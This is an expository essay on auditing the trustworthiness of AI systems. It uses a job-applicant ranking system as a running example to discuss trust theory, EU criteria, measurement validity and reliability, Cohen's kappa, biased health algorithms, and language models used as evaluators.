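# Measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems: social, ethical and legal criteria in AI auditing

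## Trust, trustworthiness and what an AI audit examines

An AI audit systematically examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, using evidence. Regulators use audits to check legal compliance, companies use them to find risks in their own products, and researchers and journalists also conduct them. Many of the laws, standards and ethics guidelines underlying this work call for "trustworthy" AI, but auditors have no ready-made test for trustworthiness.

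An auditor might be asked to check that a system for ranking job applicants is trustworthy. A software company (the provider) trained the system on the CVs of people who got jobs in the past and sold it to an employer (the deployer). When four hundred people apply to manage a warehouse, the system ranks them and a recruiter invites the top twenty to interview. The auditor can count the women in the top twenty, read the contract, feed in test applications, or ask the recruiter what happens to the applicant ranked twenty-first. Before choosing among these, she has to know what trustworthiness consists of and whose trustworthiness she is assessing.

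### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's or group's willingness to depend on someone or something at some risk to themselves. Trustworthiness means the qualities that would justify such trust. Either can exist without the other. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's point that deceivers often win trust and people who deserve it often fail to get it. For example, one applicant may be happy with a ranking system that marks down her age group without her knowing, while another refuses to deal with a system that treats everybody well. An auditor therefore cannot determine from surveys of public trust whether a system deserves that trust.

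A useful breakdown of trustworthiness comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They named three qualities that lead people to judge someone trustworthy. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that person finds acceptable. Each is a matter of degree, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. In their example, a highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation might still use an employee's admission of a mistake for the company's benefit, because the mentor has no particular attachment to the employee.

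The concept of ability applies easily to the hiring system, which may rank warehouse managers well but nurses badly. Integrity is harder to apply because someone must decide whose approval of the principles counts. An employer may accept "prefer people like those we hired before" as a principle that applicants might reject. Mayer and colleagues also insisted that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing him any. A ranking that always puts everyone over fifty at the bottom is predictable in the same way.

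Their model concerns two identifiable parties, whereas an applicant usually never meets the people who built the ranking. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a way of acting without full information, and separated trust in people one knows from trust in institutions such as law, money or science. Anthony Giddens added that a person can represent an institution, so that trust in the institution passes to the person. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues apply both ideas to AI in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (2025), and note that the two kinds of trust can also diverge, as when a patient distrusts a hospital but trusts one physician in it. An applicant might likewise trust the recruiter she spoke to, or the courts that enforce employment law, but know nothing about the provider. Luhmann thought trust was unnecessary where everything is clear and certain. An audit gives the applicant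 a little more certainty, because the auditor can examine on her behalf how the ranking is made, which she cannot do herself, and this leaves her less to take on trust.

### The objection that software can only be relied on

Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that seem to act with volition. Ryan compares three accounts of trust and argues that software falls outside any proper definition of it. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting from the evidence that they will do what one expects, whatever their motive. The affective account adds goodwill, meaning that the trusted person acts partly because someone is counting on them. On the normative account, the trusted person acts from a commitment to do what they ought to and can be blamed if they fail.

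The rational, affective and normative accounts of trust all involve confidence, a belief in competence, and vulnerability, and Ryan grants that people can have all of these towards AI. Trust differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, as when a friend gives away a secret, whereas a lift that breaks down only disappoints people. AI fails the affective and normative accounts because it has no goodwill and cannot answer for its conduct. It satisfies the rational account, but Ryan thinks that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

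One of his examples, taken from the philosopher Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him, but they have no reason to trust him. An audit would struggle to tell this man from a sincere employer, because both leave the same record. The difference would matter to his staff if enforcement lapsed. Much of what an audit can establish is conduct under certain conditions, one of which may be that somebody is checking.

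Some philosophers accept that artefacts can be trustworthy. Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an artefact has obligations of a kind, which follow from the functions its designers intended and those explained by its history. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports this view but doubts it, arguing that a tool does not have commitments in the sense trustworthiness requires. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives a more modest definition: a system is trustworthy if it can uphold predefined commitments, such as keeping accuracy above 90%. Which commitments matter depends on the context.

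This last definition sets no conditions on the software's motives, and it is enough for an auditor testing a model, who would run the same tests whichever philosopher was right. The dispute matters more for responsibility. Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI shifts blame from companies to their products, so that a car maker, for example, could disown a crash because the car had made its own decision. An audit report makes that shift easier if it certifies "the system" without naming anyone who answers for it.

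Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to the idea that compliance produces trust. They see trust as a moral relationship that people build and experience over time, and argue that a system does not become trustworthy by meeting legal, ethical and technical standards. The approaches they criticize include the EU's framework for trustworthy AI, fairness toolkits, documentation templates and checklists. An explanation of a ranking can satisfy a regulator and mean nothing to the applicant who receives it. A company can claim ethical legitimacy without changing power relations. People who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that passes every formal test. The paper proposes long-term collaboration with communities instead of compliance, drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with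 others make someone a person.

They are right that a pass mark is not trust and cannot create it on demand. But they go too far in claiming that trustworthiness is not a property a system can have by meeting standards. If the hiring system marks women down, that is a fact about its output, however good the provider's relations with the community, and somebody has to test the system to find it. Their argument does give the auditor more to examine: whom the provider consulted, what it did with their views, and whether the contact continued after the sale. A provider can keep records of all this for an auditor to inspect.

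### The people and institutions behind the system

Ryan himself accepts that we can trust the people and organisations that develop and use AI. He argues that eBay buyers rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues agree, arguing that "trustworthy AI" conflates the technical task of building systems that seldom disappoint with the moral and political responsibility of designers, developers and deployers, who can be held accountable for failures.

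If the provider and the employer are the proper objects of trust, an audit of the model alone is incomplete. The auditor also needs to know who decided to buy the system, who can overrule it, who handles complaints, and whether any of these people would notice if the rankings went wrong. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives a further reason to look beyond the model, which is that an AI system has no stake in the results of its actions. A recruiter who abuses the authority to reject people has something to lose, but when an AI system exercises the same authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper therefore emphasises how much a system can do without review, and whether the institution can see and stop a bad action before it causes harm. In the hiring case, the main question is whether a person looks at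 the rejections before they go out.

*Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) discusses public authorities, some of which use algorithms to select job offers for the unemployed. It treats the software, the administrative practices around it and the rules that govern it as a single object of study. One of its cases is a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud. The algorithm was biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes, and it violated privacy. A fraud score harms a family only once officials act on it, so an auditor has to examine the officials' procedures as well as the score.

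### The seven requirements of the 2019 EU guidelines

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are an influential attempt to define "trustworthy". The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission, wrote them after a consultation on a first draft that drew more than 500 comments. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. It then set seven requirements, which the table lists, each with a question an auditor might ask about the hiring system.

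| Requirement | Content | A question about the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Informed human decisions, fundamental rights, proper oversight | Can the recruiter move an applicant up the list, and does that ever happen? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results, a fallback plan | Does the same CV get the same score tomorrow? |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, legitimate access | Who can open the CVs, and how long does the provider keep them? |
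| Transparency | Traceability, explanations that suit their audience, notice that AI is in use | Do applicants know that software ranks them? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for disabled people, involvement of those concerned | Can a blind applicant complete the form? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefit to everyone, including future generations; care for the environment | How does the system change recruiters' work? |
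| Accountability | Responsibility for outcomes, auditability, redress | Can whoever hears a complaint change the result? |

The guidelines leave "lawful" largely aside and concentrate on "ethical" and "robust". Of the seven requirements, technical robustness and safety belongs to "robust", and most of the others spell out "ethical". Data protection and discrimination law nevertheless already cover much of what the guidelines call privacy and fairness. An employer could do well on all seven and still break a rule that appears in none of them, such as a national duty to consult staff representatives before introducing the software.

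The guidelines are also not binding. In July 2020 the expert group turned them into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues found the term "trustworthiness" in only two of its binding provisions, the statement of purpose and the article on voluntary codes of conduct. An auditor who checks compliance with the Act is therefore checking particular duties, and trustworthiness is the reason lawmakers give for those duties.

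### Legal, ethical and social criteria

To check a system against a value, an auditor needs criteria, the conditions that must hold for the value to count as fulfilled. Legal criteria come from duties in law. The AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists risk management, technical documentation and performance logs among the Act's requirements. One legal criterion is that the provider of the hiring system keeps such logs, which is fairly easy to check.

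Ethical criteria rest on values that go beyond the law. Data protection law may sometimes let a provider train its system on old CVs without asking the people who wrote them. Amugongo and colleagues hold that building AI on data scraped from the internet without the owners' consent fails to respect them as persons. A provider that took the same view of CVs would use only those whose writers had agreed, and an auditor could check this by comparing the training data with the consent records.

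Social criteria concern effects on groups, on work and on institutions. Suppose most of the large employers in a town buy the same system for ranking job applicants. Someone who ranks low with one employer will probably rank low with the others, and may find no work there, even if each employer follows the law and acts with care. An audit of a single employer would not show this effect, so the auditor would need data from all of them.

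Some problems are legal, ethical and social at once. If the system ranks women below equally qualified men, the employer may be breaking discrimination law, the women are treated unfairly, and over the years fewer women become warehouse managers. The same selection figures are evidence on all three points, but not equally good evidence. A gap that a court would tolerate may still be unfair, and one employer's records hardly show the long-run effect on the occupation. Auditors also have to check whether a figure measures what it is supposed to measure (its validity) and whether a second auditor would get the same figure (its reliability).

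### Who carries out an audit, and what they examine

In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) traces AI auditing to financial accounting, safety engineering and the social sciences, which gave it rather different ideas of what an audit is for. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. In the 1980s auditors began to assess whether a company's processes kept risks down, as well as checking past transactions. Michael Power, whom Mökander cites, called the result a "ritual of verification" whose main function is to produce comfort.

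Safety auditors check whether a business follows its own policies and the law, using interviews as well as checklists. They have learned that flawed requirements and handling errors cause most accidents with engineered systems, while broken components cause few. They have also learned that an audit can become box-ticking, which leaves people feeling safer than they are.

In the social sciences, an "audit study" is a field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, similar except for the names, and found that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. Researchers in this tradition often set out to expose an injustice, whereas commercial auditors tend to reassure. An applicant cannot tell from the word "audit" on a report about a hiring system which of these aims its author had.

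It helps to know who conducted an audit. Internal auditors work for the provider or the employer. They can inspect code and training data before the product goes on sale, when faults are cheapest to fix, but according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not regard them as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Contracted auditors, such as the professional services firms that have moved into AI from accounting, are external, but the client pays them and usually decides what they may examine. Independent auditors include researchers, journalists, civil society groups and public bodies. For instance, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Independent auditors often lack access, which intellectual property rights and privacy law can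 both restrict. The EU also has notified bodies, independent organisations that member states designate to assess whether certain high-risk systems, including biometric ones, conform to the AI Act.

Mökander distinguishes audits by what they examine. In technology-oriented audits, the auditor varies a system's inputs and studies its outputs, while process-oriented audits examine a provider's governance and quality management. He argues that auditing needs both, as well as attention to a system's effects in use over time. For the hiring system, the auditor therefore reads the organisation's approvals, documentation and complaints file, tests the model with pairs of CVs that differ in one respect, and watches what the recruiter does with the list.

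An audit can reach different conclusions about the provider, the model and how the model is used. A provider with excellent procedures may still sell a model trained on fifteen years of biased hiring decisions. Even if a model treats men and women alike in every test, a recruiter using it may read only the first ten names and skip anyone who took time out to raise children.

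## Measurement theory: from a contested idea to something countable

An auditor cannot directly observe whether the hiring system ranks applicants fairly. She has to infer it from CVs, scores and interview lists. Social scientists call an abstract quality like fairness a construct. They have been measuring constructs such as democracy, ideology and media bias for over fifty years, and have developed measurement theory to do so.

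Even a property as simple as height must be defined before it can be measured. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) point out that someone must decide whether shoes and hair count, and that for a person in a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Each measurement also contains an error, e, so a person whose true height is h is measured as h + e. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements comes close to h. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging those reports exaggerates the difference between men and women, however many reports there are. An auditor must likewise decide what "fair" means and watch for errors that are larger or more frequent for one group.

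### Four levels, from idea to number

In *Measurement Validity*, the political scientists Adcock and Collier (2001) separated four levels of measurement, which Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted to generative AI in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including what to count. The instruments are the tools and procedures used for counting, and the measurements are the resulting values.

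Four processes connect these levels. Systematisation narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalisation turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments to produce measurements. Interrogation checks whether the measurements, the instruments and the definition are valid.

Wallach and colleagues illustrate this with text that demeans social groups, produced by a system built on a large language model. The background concept covers every social group and every view of what demeans one. They narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and adopt a definition from earlier research, under which demeaning text has dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about what this covers, so the researchers look for specific patterns suggested by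 studies of language, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text in that output.

Once the researchers know what to count, they have to build a way to count it. This step, operationalisation, begins with choosing readers. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot study to expose ambiguities.

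During application, researchers choose a set of outputs to measure, and that choice affects what the result means. A random sample from ordinary use shows how much demeaning text a typical user would see. Outputs from people trying to provoke the system are more useful to a team building a filter, but they do not show what ordinary users see. During interrogation, a colleague might notice that the list of patterns omits slurs. People with disabilities might point out that the researchers also missed the pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational".

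The auditor can take "fair ranking of applicants" through the same levels. The figures here are invented.

| Level | Fair ranking of applicants |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything applicants, employers, courts and philosophers mean by a fair ranking |
| Systematised concept | Qualified women reach the top twenty at the same rate as qualified men, where "qualified" means meeting every requirement in the job advertisement |
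| Instruments | Two trained assessors, a written guide for checking CVs against the advertisement, and a rule for calculating the two rates |
| Measurements | 3 of 60 qualified women (5%) and 17 of 170 qualified men (10%) reached the top twenty |

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, offer only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers therefore had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and might disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

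### Where affected people can object

The best time for affected people to object is after the definition is written and before the instrument is built. A woman who applied for the warehouse job may be unable to criticise software, but she can read the definition in the table. She might point out that the advertisement asks for five years of unbroken experience, which excludes many mothers before the counting starts. If the auditor agrees, the auditor can easily change the meaning of "qualified" at this stage. Later, the same choice will be in an assessor's guide or in code, which, as Wallach and colleagues observe, people outside the field find hard to engage with. They add that people who were not consulted about the definition may feel excluded even if someone asks for their views at the checking stage.

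An agreement reached this way can still become outdated. Wallach and colleagues expect designers to revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. If the auditor drops disabled applicants from the measure because the data are too expensive to collect, the people she consulted have agreed to a definition she no longer uses. She should tell them, and keep each version of the definition so that they can see what changed.

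### Reliability, and a correction for luck

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different assessors, give the same result. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a measurement stays the same over time when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. The auditor can test her own instrument by giving her assessors the same CVs again a month later. If they now find 75 qualified women instead of 60, the women's rate falls from 5% to 4% although the ranking has not changed.

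A perfectly consistent measurement can still be wrong. The textbook chapter *Scale reliability and validity* gives the example of a weighing scale that always shows ten pounds too little, so its readings are reliable but not valid.

Agreement between assessors is harder to interpret than it looks, because people sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two assessors read the same 100 CVs, and each marks 90 as qualified and 10 as unqualified. They agree on 84 of them, calling 82 qualified and 2 unqualified. But if both had handed out their marks at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82 CVs, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the agreement beyond chance that the assessors achieved with the most they could have achieved:

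κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each assessor had marked half the CVs as qualified, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. The calculation also works for two auditors who each judge whether the same companies comply with a rule.

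Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, warns that Cohen's kappa suits only studies where the same two assessors sort every item into unordered categories. Larger panels need related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for scoring fairness or safety, and 0.80 where the score decides whether a system may be deployed or complies with the law. The assessors with a kappa of 0.11 would need a much better guide before anyone could rely on their count of qualified women.

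### Seven lenses for validity

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct. Nobody has a true fairness score to compare the auditor's figures with, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues call these lenses and apply them to the definition of the construct as well as to the measurement instrument.

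Face validity means that the definition and the results look reasonable. If the auditor's figures showed the system favouring women, but the recruiter could remember interviewing only three women all year, she would look for a mistake in the data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Holstein and colleagues, 2022) calls this a necessary but very weak requirement, since a measure can meet it and still be invalid.

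A measure has content validity if it covers what matters in the construct and nothing else. Content validity has three parts. The first is whether people dispute the construct, as they do with fairness. The second is whether the indicators are the right ones. The auditor's measure compares women with men but ignores age, disability and whether rejected applicants get a reason. The third is whether the indicators combine in the right way. Her rule counts first and twentieth place alike, so if the recruiter reads only the first ten names, three women in places eighteen to twenty count as successes but never get a call.

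To check convergent validity, the auditor compares her figures with an established measure of the same thing, such as a test with paired CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Agreement supports her figures only if the two measures do not share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that scores from COMPAS, an American system for predicting reoffending, would probably match those of other systems that also use arrests as a stand-in for crime.

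A measure has discriminant validity if it does not vary with things it should be unrelated to. The auditor's measure falls short of this if she reports the gap in percentage points, because that figure partly depends on how popular the job is. Suppose ten times as many people apply for the same twenty interviews, and 3 of 600 qualified women and 17 of 1,700 qualified men get one. The gap shrinks from five points to half a point, although a qualified man is still twice as likely as a qualified woman to be invited. Dividing one rate by the other would remove this dependence.

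Two more lenses concern a measure's usefulness. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. For instance, vacancies with large gaps should attract more complaints from women. A measure has hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers already have good reason to believe. Models trained on biased decisions tend to repeat them, so a model trained on the records of an employer who seldom hired women should show a larger gap than one trained on balanced records. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two kinds of validity is blurred, and some researchers merge them.

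Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. American school districts used scores like Tim Clifford's to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, and schools responded by manipulating the scores and teaching to the test. A provider who knows that auditors count the women in the top twenty could move a few just inside it and change nothing else. The choice of which groups to count also has consequences, since a provider under pressure to treat women better may pay less attention to disabled applicants.

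Validity is a matter of degree, so the seven lenses do not yield a pass or a fail. Wallach and colleagues concede that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, only that high-stakes uses demand more. Validity also depends on context, so a measure that worked for warehouse managers needs checking again before anyone applies it to nurses.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

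The hiring system is itself a measuring instrument, because the provider sells its score as a measure of an applicant's suitability. Coston and colleagues argue that the validity of such a score has to come before questions of fairness. They say it is hard to judge whether a system matches people's values if it does not predict what its users think it predicts.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined a system with this fault. American health systems and insurers use commercial software to select the patients with the greatest health needs for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm in the study used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and treated cost as a stand-in for need. It did not use race. The researchers obtained its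 scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' later costs and how ill they were.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average, and white patients $34,059. But the score failed as a measure of need. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. This was because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several causes, including poverty-related barriers to care, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

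To gauge the size of the problem, they simulated a selection without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows the size of the gap, not the results of an actual algorithm.

The researchers then trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what the algorithms had to predict. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target combining predicted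 health with predicted cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may look healthier than they are. But the finding does not depend on that count alone. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

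Jacobs and Wallach use the study to illustrate two of the lenses. The scores lacked discriminant validity, because they varied with race in a way that health needs do not. They also lacked predictive validity, because Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the cost forecasts would have found nothing wrong.

The hiring system could have the same fault. It learned from people who got jobs in the past, so its score predicts whom recruiters would have hired, a convenient stand-in for ability, as cost was for need. An auditor who compares the scores only with past hiring decisions may find them very accurate. She needs evidence of ability that does not come from those decisions, such as work samples. Supervisors' ratings may not help much, since Obermeyer and colleagues note that racial and gender bias affects them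 too.

### Disputes over metrics and disputes over fairness

In its audit of COMPAS, ProPublica objected that the system wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the system's maker, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true, but a system generally cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides had different ideas of fairness, rather than rival measurements of the same idea. ProPublica wanted the burden of mistakes to be comparable between the groups, while Northpointe wanted a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

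A similar disagreement could arise over the warehouse job. An applicant may say that a system is fair if equally qualified women and men have the same chance of an interview. The employer may say that it is fair if a score of 80 predicts the same job performance for a woman as for a man. Neither has miscalculated, and more data will not settle their disagreement. Even if they agree that similar people deserve similar treatment, they still have to decide who counts as similar. For example, they may disagree about whether eight years of warehouse work is similar to four years of it and four years raising children. Jacobs and Wallach worry that when experts present such choices as mathematics, the people most affected cannot take part in making them.

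They are right about COMPAS, but their argument does not cover every disagreement about a metric, nor do they claim it does. Two auditors who accept the definition in the table may still disagree about whether to believe what applicants write about their own experience, and better evidence could settle that. Adcock and Collier also wanted researchers to separate measurement problems from disputes about concepts. The mathematics did partly obscure the choice over COMPAS, but it also showed that a choice was unavoidable, which people arguing about values needed to know.

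### Can anyone measure a contested concept?

Some social scientists hold that researchers must agree on a single understanding of a construct before they can establish content validity. People have disagreed about fairness for millennia, so by this standard nobody can measure it. Jacobs and Wallach think it is enough for researchers to state which understanding they are measuring, because they often need to measure contested things.

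Their answer works for the figures in the table. Someone who rejects the auditor's definition can still check whether 3 of 60 qualified women reached the top twenty, but disputes whether that figure justifies the word "fair". The long history of measuring democracy also supports Jacobs and Wallach, but only slightly, because it shows that researchers find such measures useful and does not settle whether they are valid.

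A clearly stated definition can still be a bad one. A provider could define a fair ranking as one that ignores applicants' names, say so openly, and pass its own test. Some ideas of fairness are also hard to capture with this kind of counting. Jacobs and Wallach cite four accounts of equal opportunity by the philosopher Richard Arneson, and think comparisons between groups could capture at most one or two. If an applicant believes fairness means getting a hearing and a reason, two percentages won't show whether she got them. The auditor would have to look at the complaints file or talk to people.

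In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) goes further and argues that instruments help to create what they observe. She wants evaluations of generative AI to show a distribution of values instead of a single verdict. For the hiring system, this could mean publishing several fairness figures, each with its own definition. That would be more honest than one score, but the employer must still decide whether to use the system, and someone has to choose which figures to base that decision on. An auditor can therefore measure or certify a system's fairness only under a stated definition.

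### Language models as measuring instruments

Auditors can increasingly use a language model to read documents. It could, for example, go through thousands of rejection letters and mark those that give a job-related reason. In measurement theory, a model used this way is an instrument and is subject to the same checks as any other.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines the use of language models as judges of other models' output. Researchers had mostly defended the practice by showing that the models' scores correlate with people's, which is evidence of convergent validity. But the human scores may not be valid either. In a widely used test of text summaries, human readers rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at once. Later studies gave language models other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes a different definition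 of fluency or none. Models also tend to mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Similarly, a model asked whether a rejection letter gives a proper reason might give a high score to a letter that is merely polite.

Caban looked at evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 of 55 papers reported no agreement figure corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of them involved no rating, so this is not an estimate for the whole field. One study Caban cites found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in a test. A fixed scoring rule could give the same wrong result every time.

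Caban also proposes combining an evaluation's weaknesses by multiplication. If an evaluation keeps 70% of its validity when someone generates the tasks, 80% when software simulates the users and 75% when a judge scores the results, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% remains. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it assumes the three losses are independent. It also multiplies quantities that measure different things, so the 42% is best read as a warning that errors accumulate.

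As part of the survey, Caban had three language models classify the same 55 papers. The models and Caban agreed well on which agreement statistic a paper reported (alpha of 0.83), but less well on whether the paper had used it correctly (0.55). Between 8 and 10% of the quotations that the models gave as evidence were not in the papers. An auditor could probably use a model to find out whether a provider's documents name someone responsible for complaints, as long as she checks the quotation. She should be much more cautious about letting it judge whether the complaints procedure is adequate.

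Changing the model or the wording of its instructions can alter the size of an estimated effect and even reverse its direction, according to *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists (Dell and Rambachan, 2026). Checking that several models agree is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models learn from overlapping data and tend to make the same mistakes. In a comparison that Caban cites, a panel of three models agreed with human readers less well (κ = 0.43) than a single small model did (κ = 0.57), while the two human readers agreed with each other far better (κ = 0.84).

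Dell and Rambachan recommend having people label a random sample and using their labels to correct the model's figures. Suppose a model finds a job-related reason in 40% of 10,000 rejection letters. Trained assessors read a random sample of 500 and find such a reason in 29% of them, while the model found one in 41% of the same 500. The model overcounts by 12 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected figure for all the letters is 40 − 12 = 28%.

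The method requires no assumptions about how the model works. The model can be inaccurate, but a less accurate one leaves a wider margin of error. That margin depends mainly on how many letters the assessors read, so running the model on another 10,000 would hardly narrow it. The correction also relies on the assessors' definition of a job-related reason. If their guide counts "not the right fit for our team" as one, the 28% includes every letter that gives that reason.

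## Comparing frameworks: which social, ethical and legal criteria they use

Auditors usually take their criteria from a published framework. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 AI ethics frameworks have appeared since 2016. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, reports wide agreement on principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight, but also that people interpret these principles differently and find them hard to measure. An auditor who switches frameworks may therefore have to answer quite different questions under the same headings.

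### How researchers compare documents

Researchers compare frameworks much as they would analyse interviews or newspaper articles. They select the texts, list the features to look for (the codes), and record which features each text contains. A second reader independently codes at least some of the texts, so the researchers can check how well the two readers agree before counting the features.

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared how seven laws, standards and guidelines use the word "transparency". They answered 24 questions about each document with yes, no or unclear, such as whether it relates transparency to training data. At least two of them read each document. If they disagreed, a group of at least five discussed the answer and recorded "unclear" if it could not fully agree.

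Coding of this kind takes judgement. Genovesi and colleagues counted what a document clearly implies as well as what it states. For example, the engineering standard IEEE 7000 mentions specifications for collecting data and for data formats. The passage does not name the development stage, but the researchers coded it as a transparency requirement for that stage because developers mostly use data then. A stricter reader might have answered "unclear". Discussion gives each question a single answer but does not show how often two readers agreed beforehand. A kappa statistic calculated from their first answers would measure that agreement.

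The choice of texts also affects the counts. Sewandono (2023) coded fourteen auditing frameworks for a master's thesis, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. Academic frameworks typically covered particular aspects of trustworthiness, while those from auditing and regulatory bodies tended to be the most extensive. A sample of mostly academic frameworks would therefore make some criteria look rarer than they are. Sewandono also interviewed auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm, who were assembling their questions from several frameworks and had trouble deciding which were relevant. A comparison can at least show them which criteria they would miss by relying on only one framework.

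### The main frameworks and their current versions

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment checklist based on the 2019 EU guidelines. The group finalised the questions after a pilot that included fifty interviews with companies. ALTAI suggests that designers, data scientists, procurement officers, front-line staff, lawyers and managers answer the questions together, but its examples do not include people such as job applicants. It says organisations should first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, children's rights, data protection and freedom of expression. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed in this way meets the guidelines' seven requirements.

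The German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS publishes a more technical catalogue for developers and assessors. As Genovesi and colleagues describe it, the developer analyses the risks, sets measurable targets, lists steps for reaching them, and argues that those steps are enough. For example, the provider of the hiring system might set a maximum gap between the selection rates of women and men. The assessor could then check the actual gap and the reasons for choosing that maximum.

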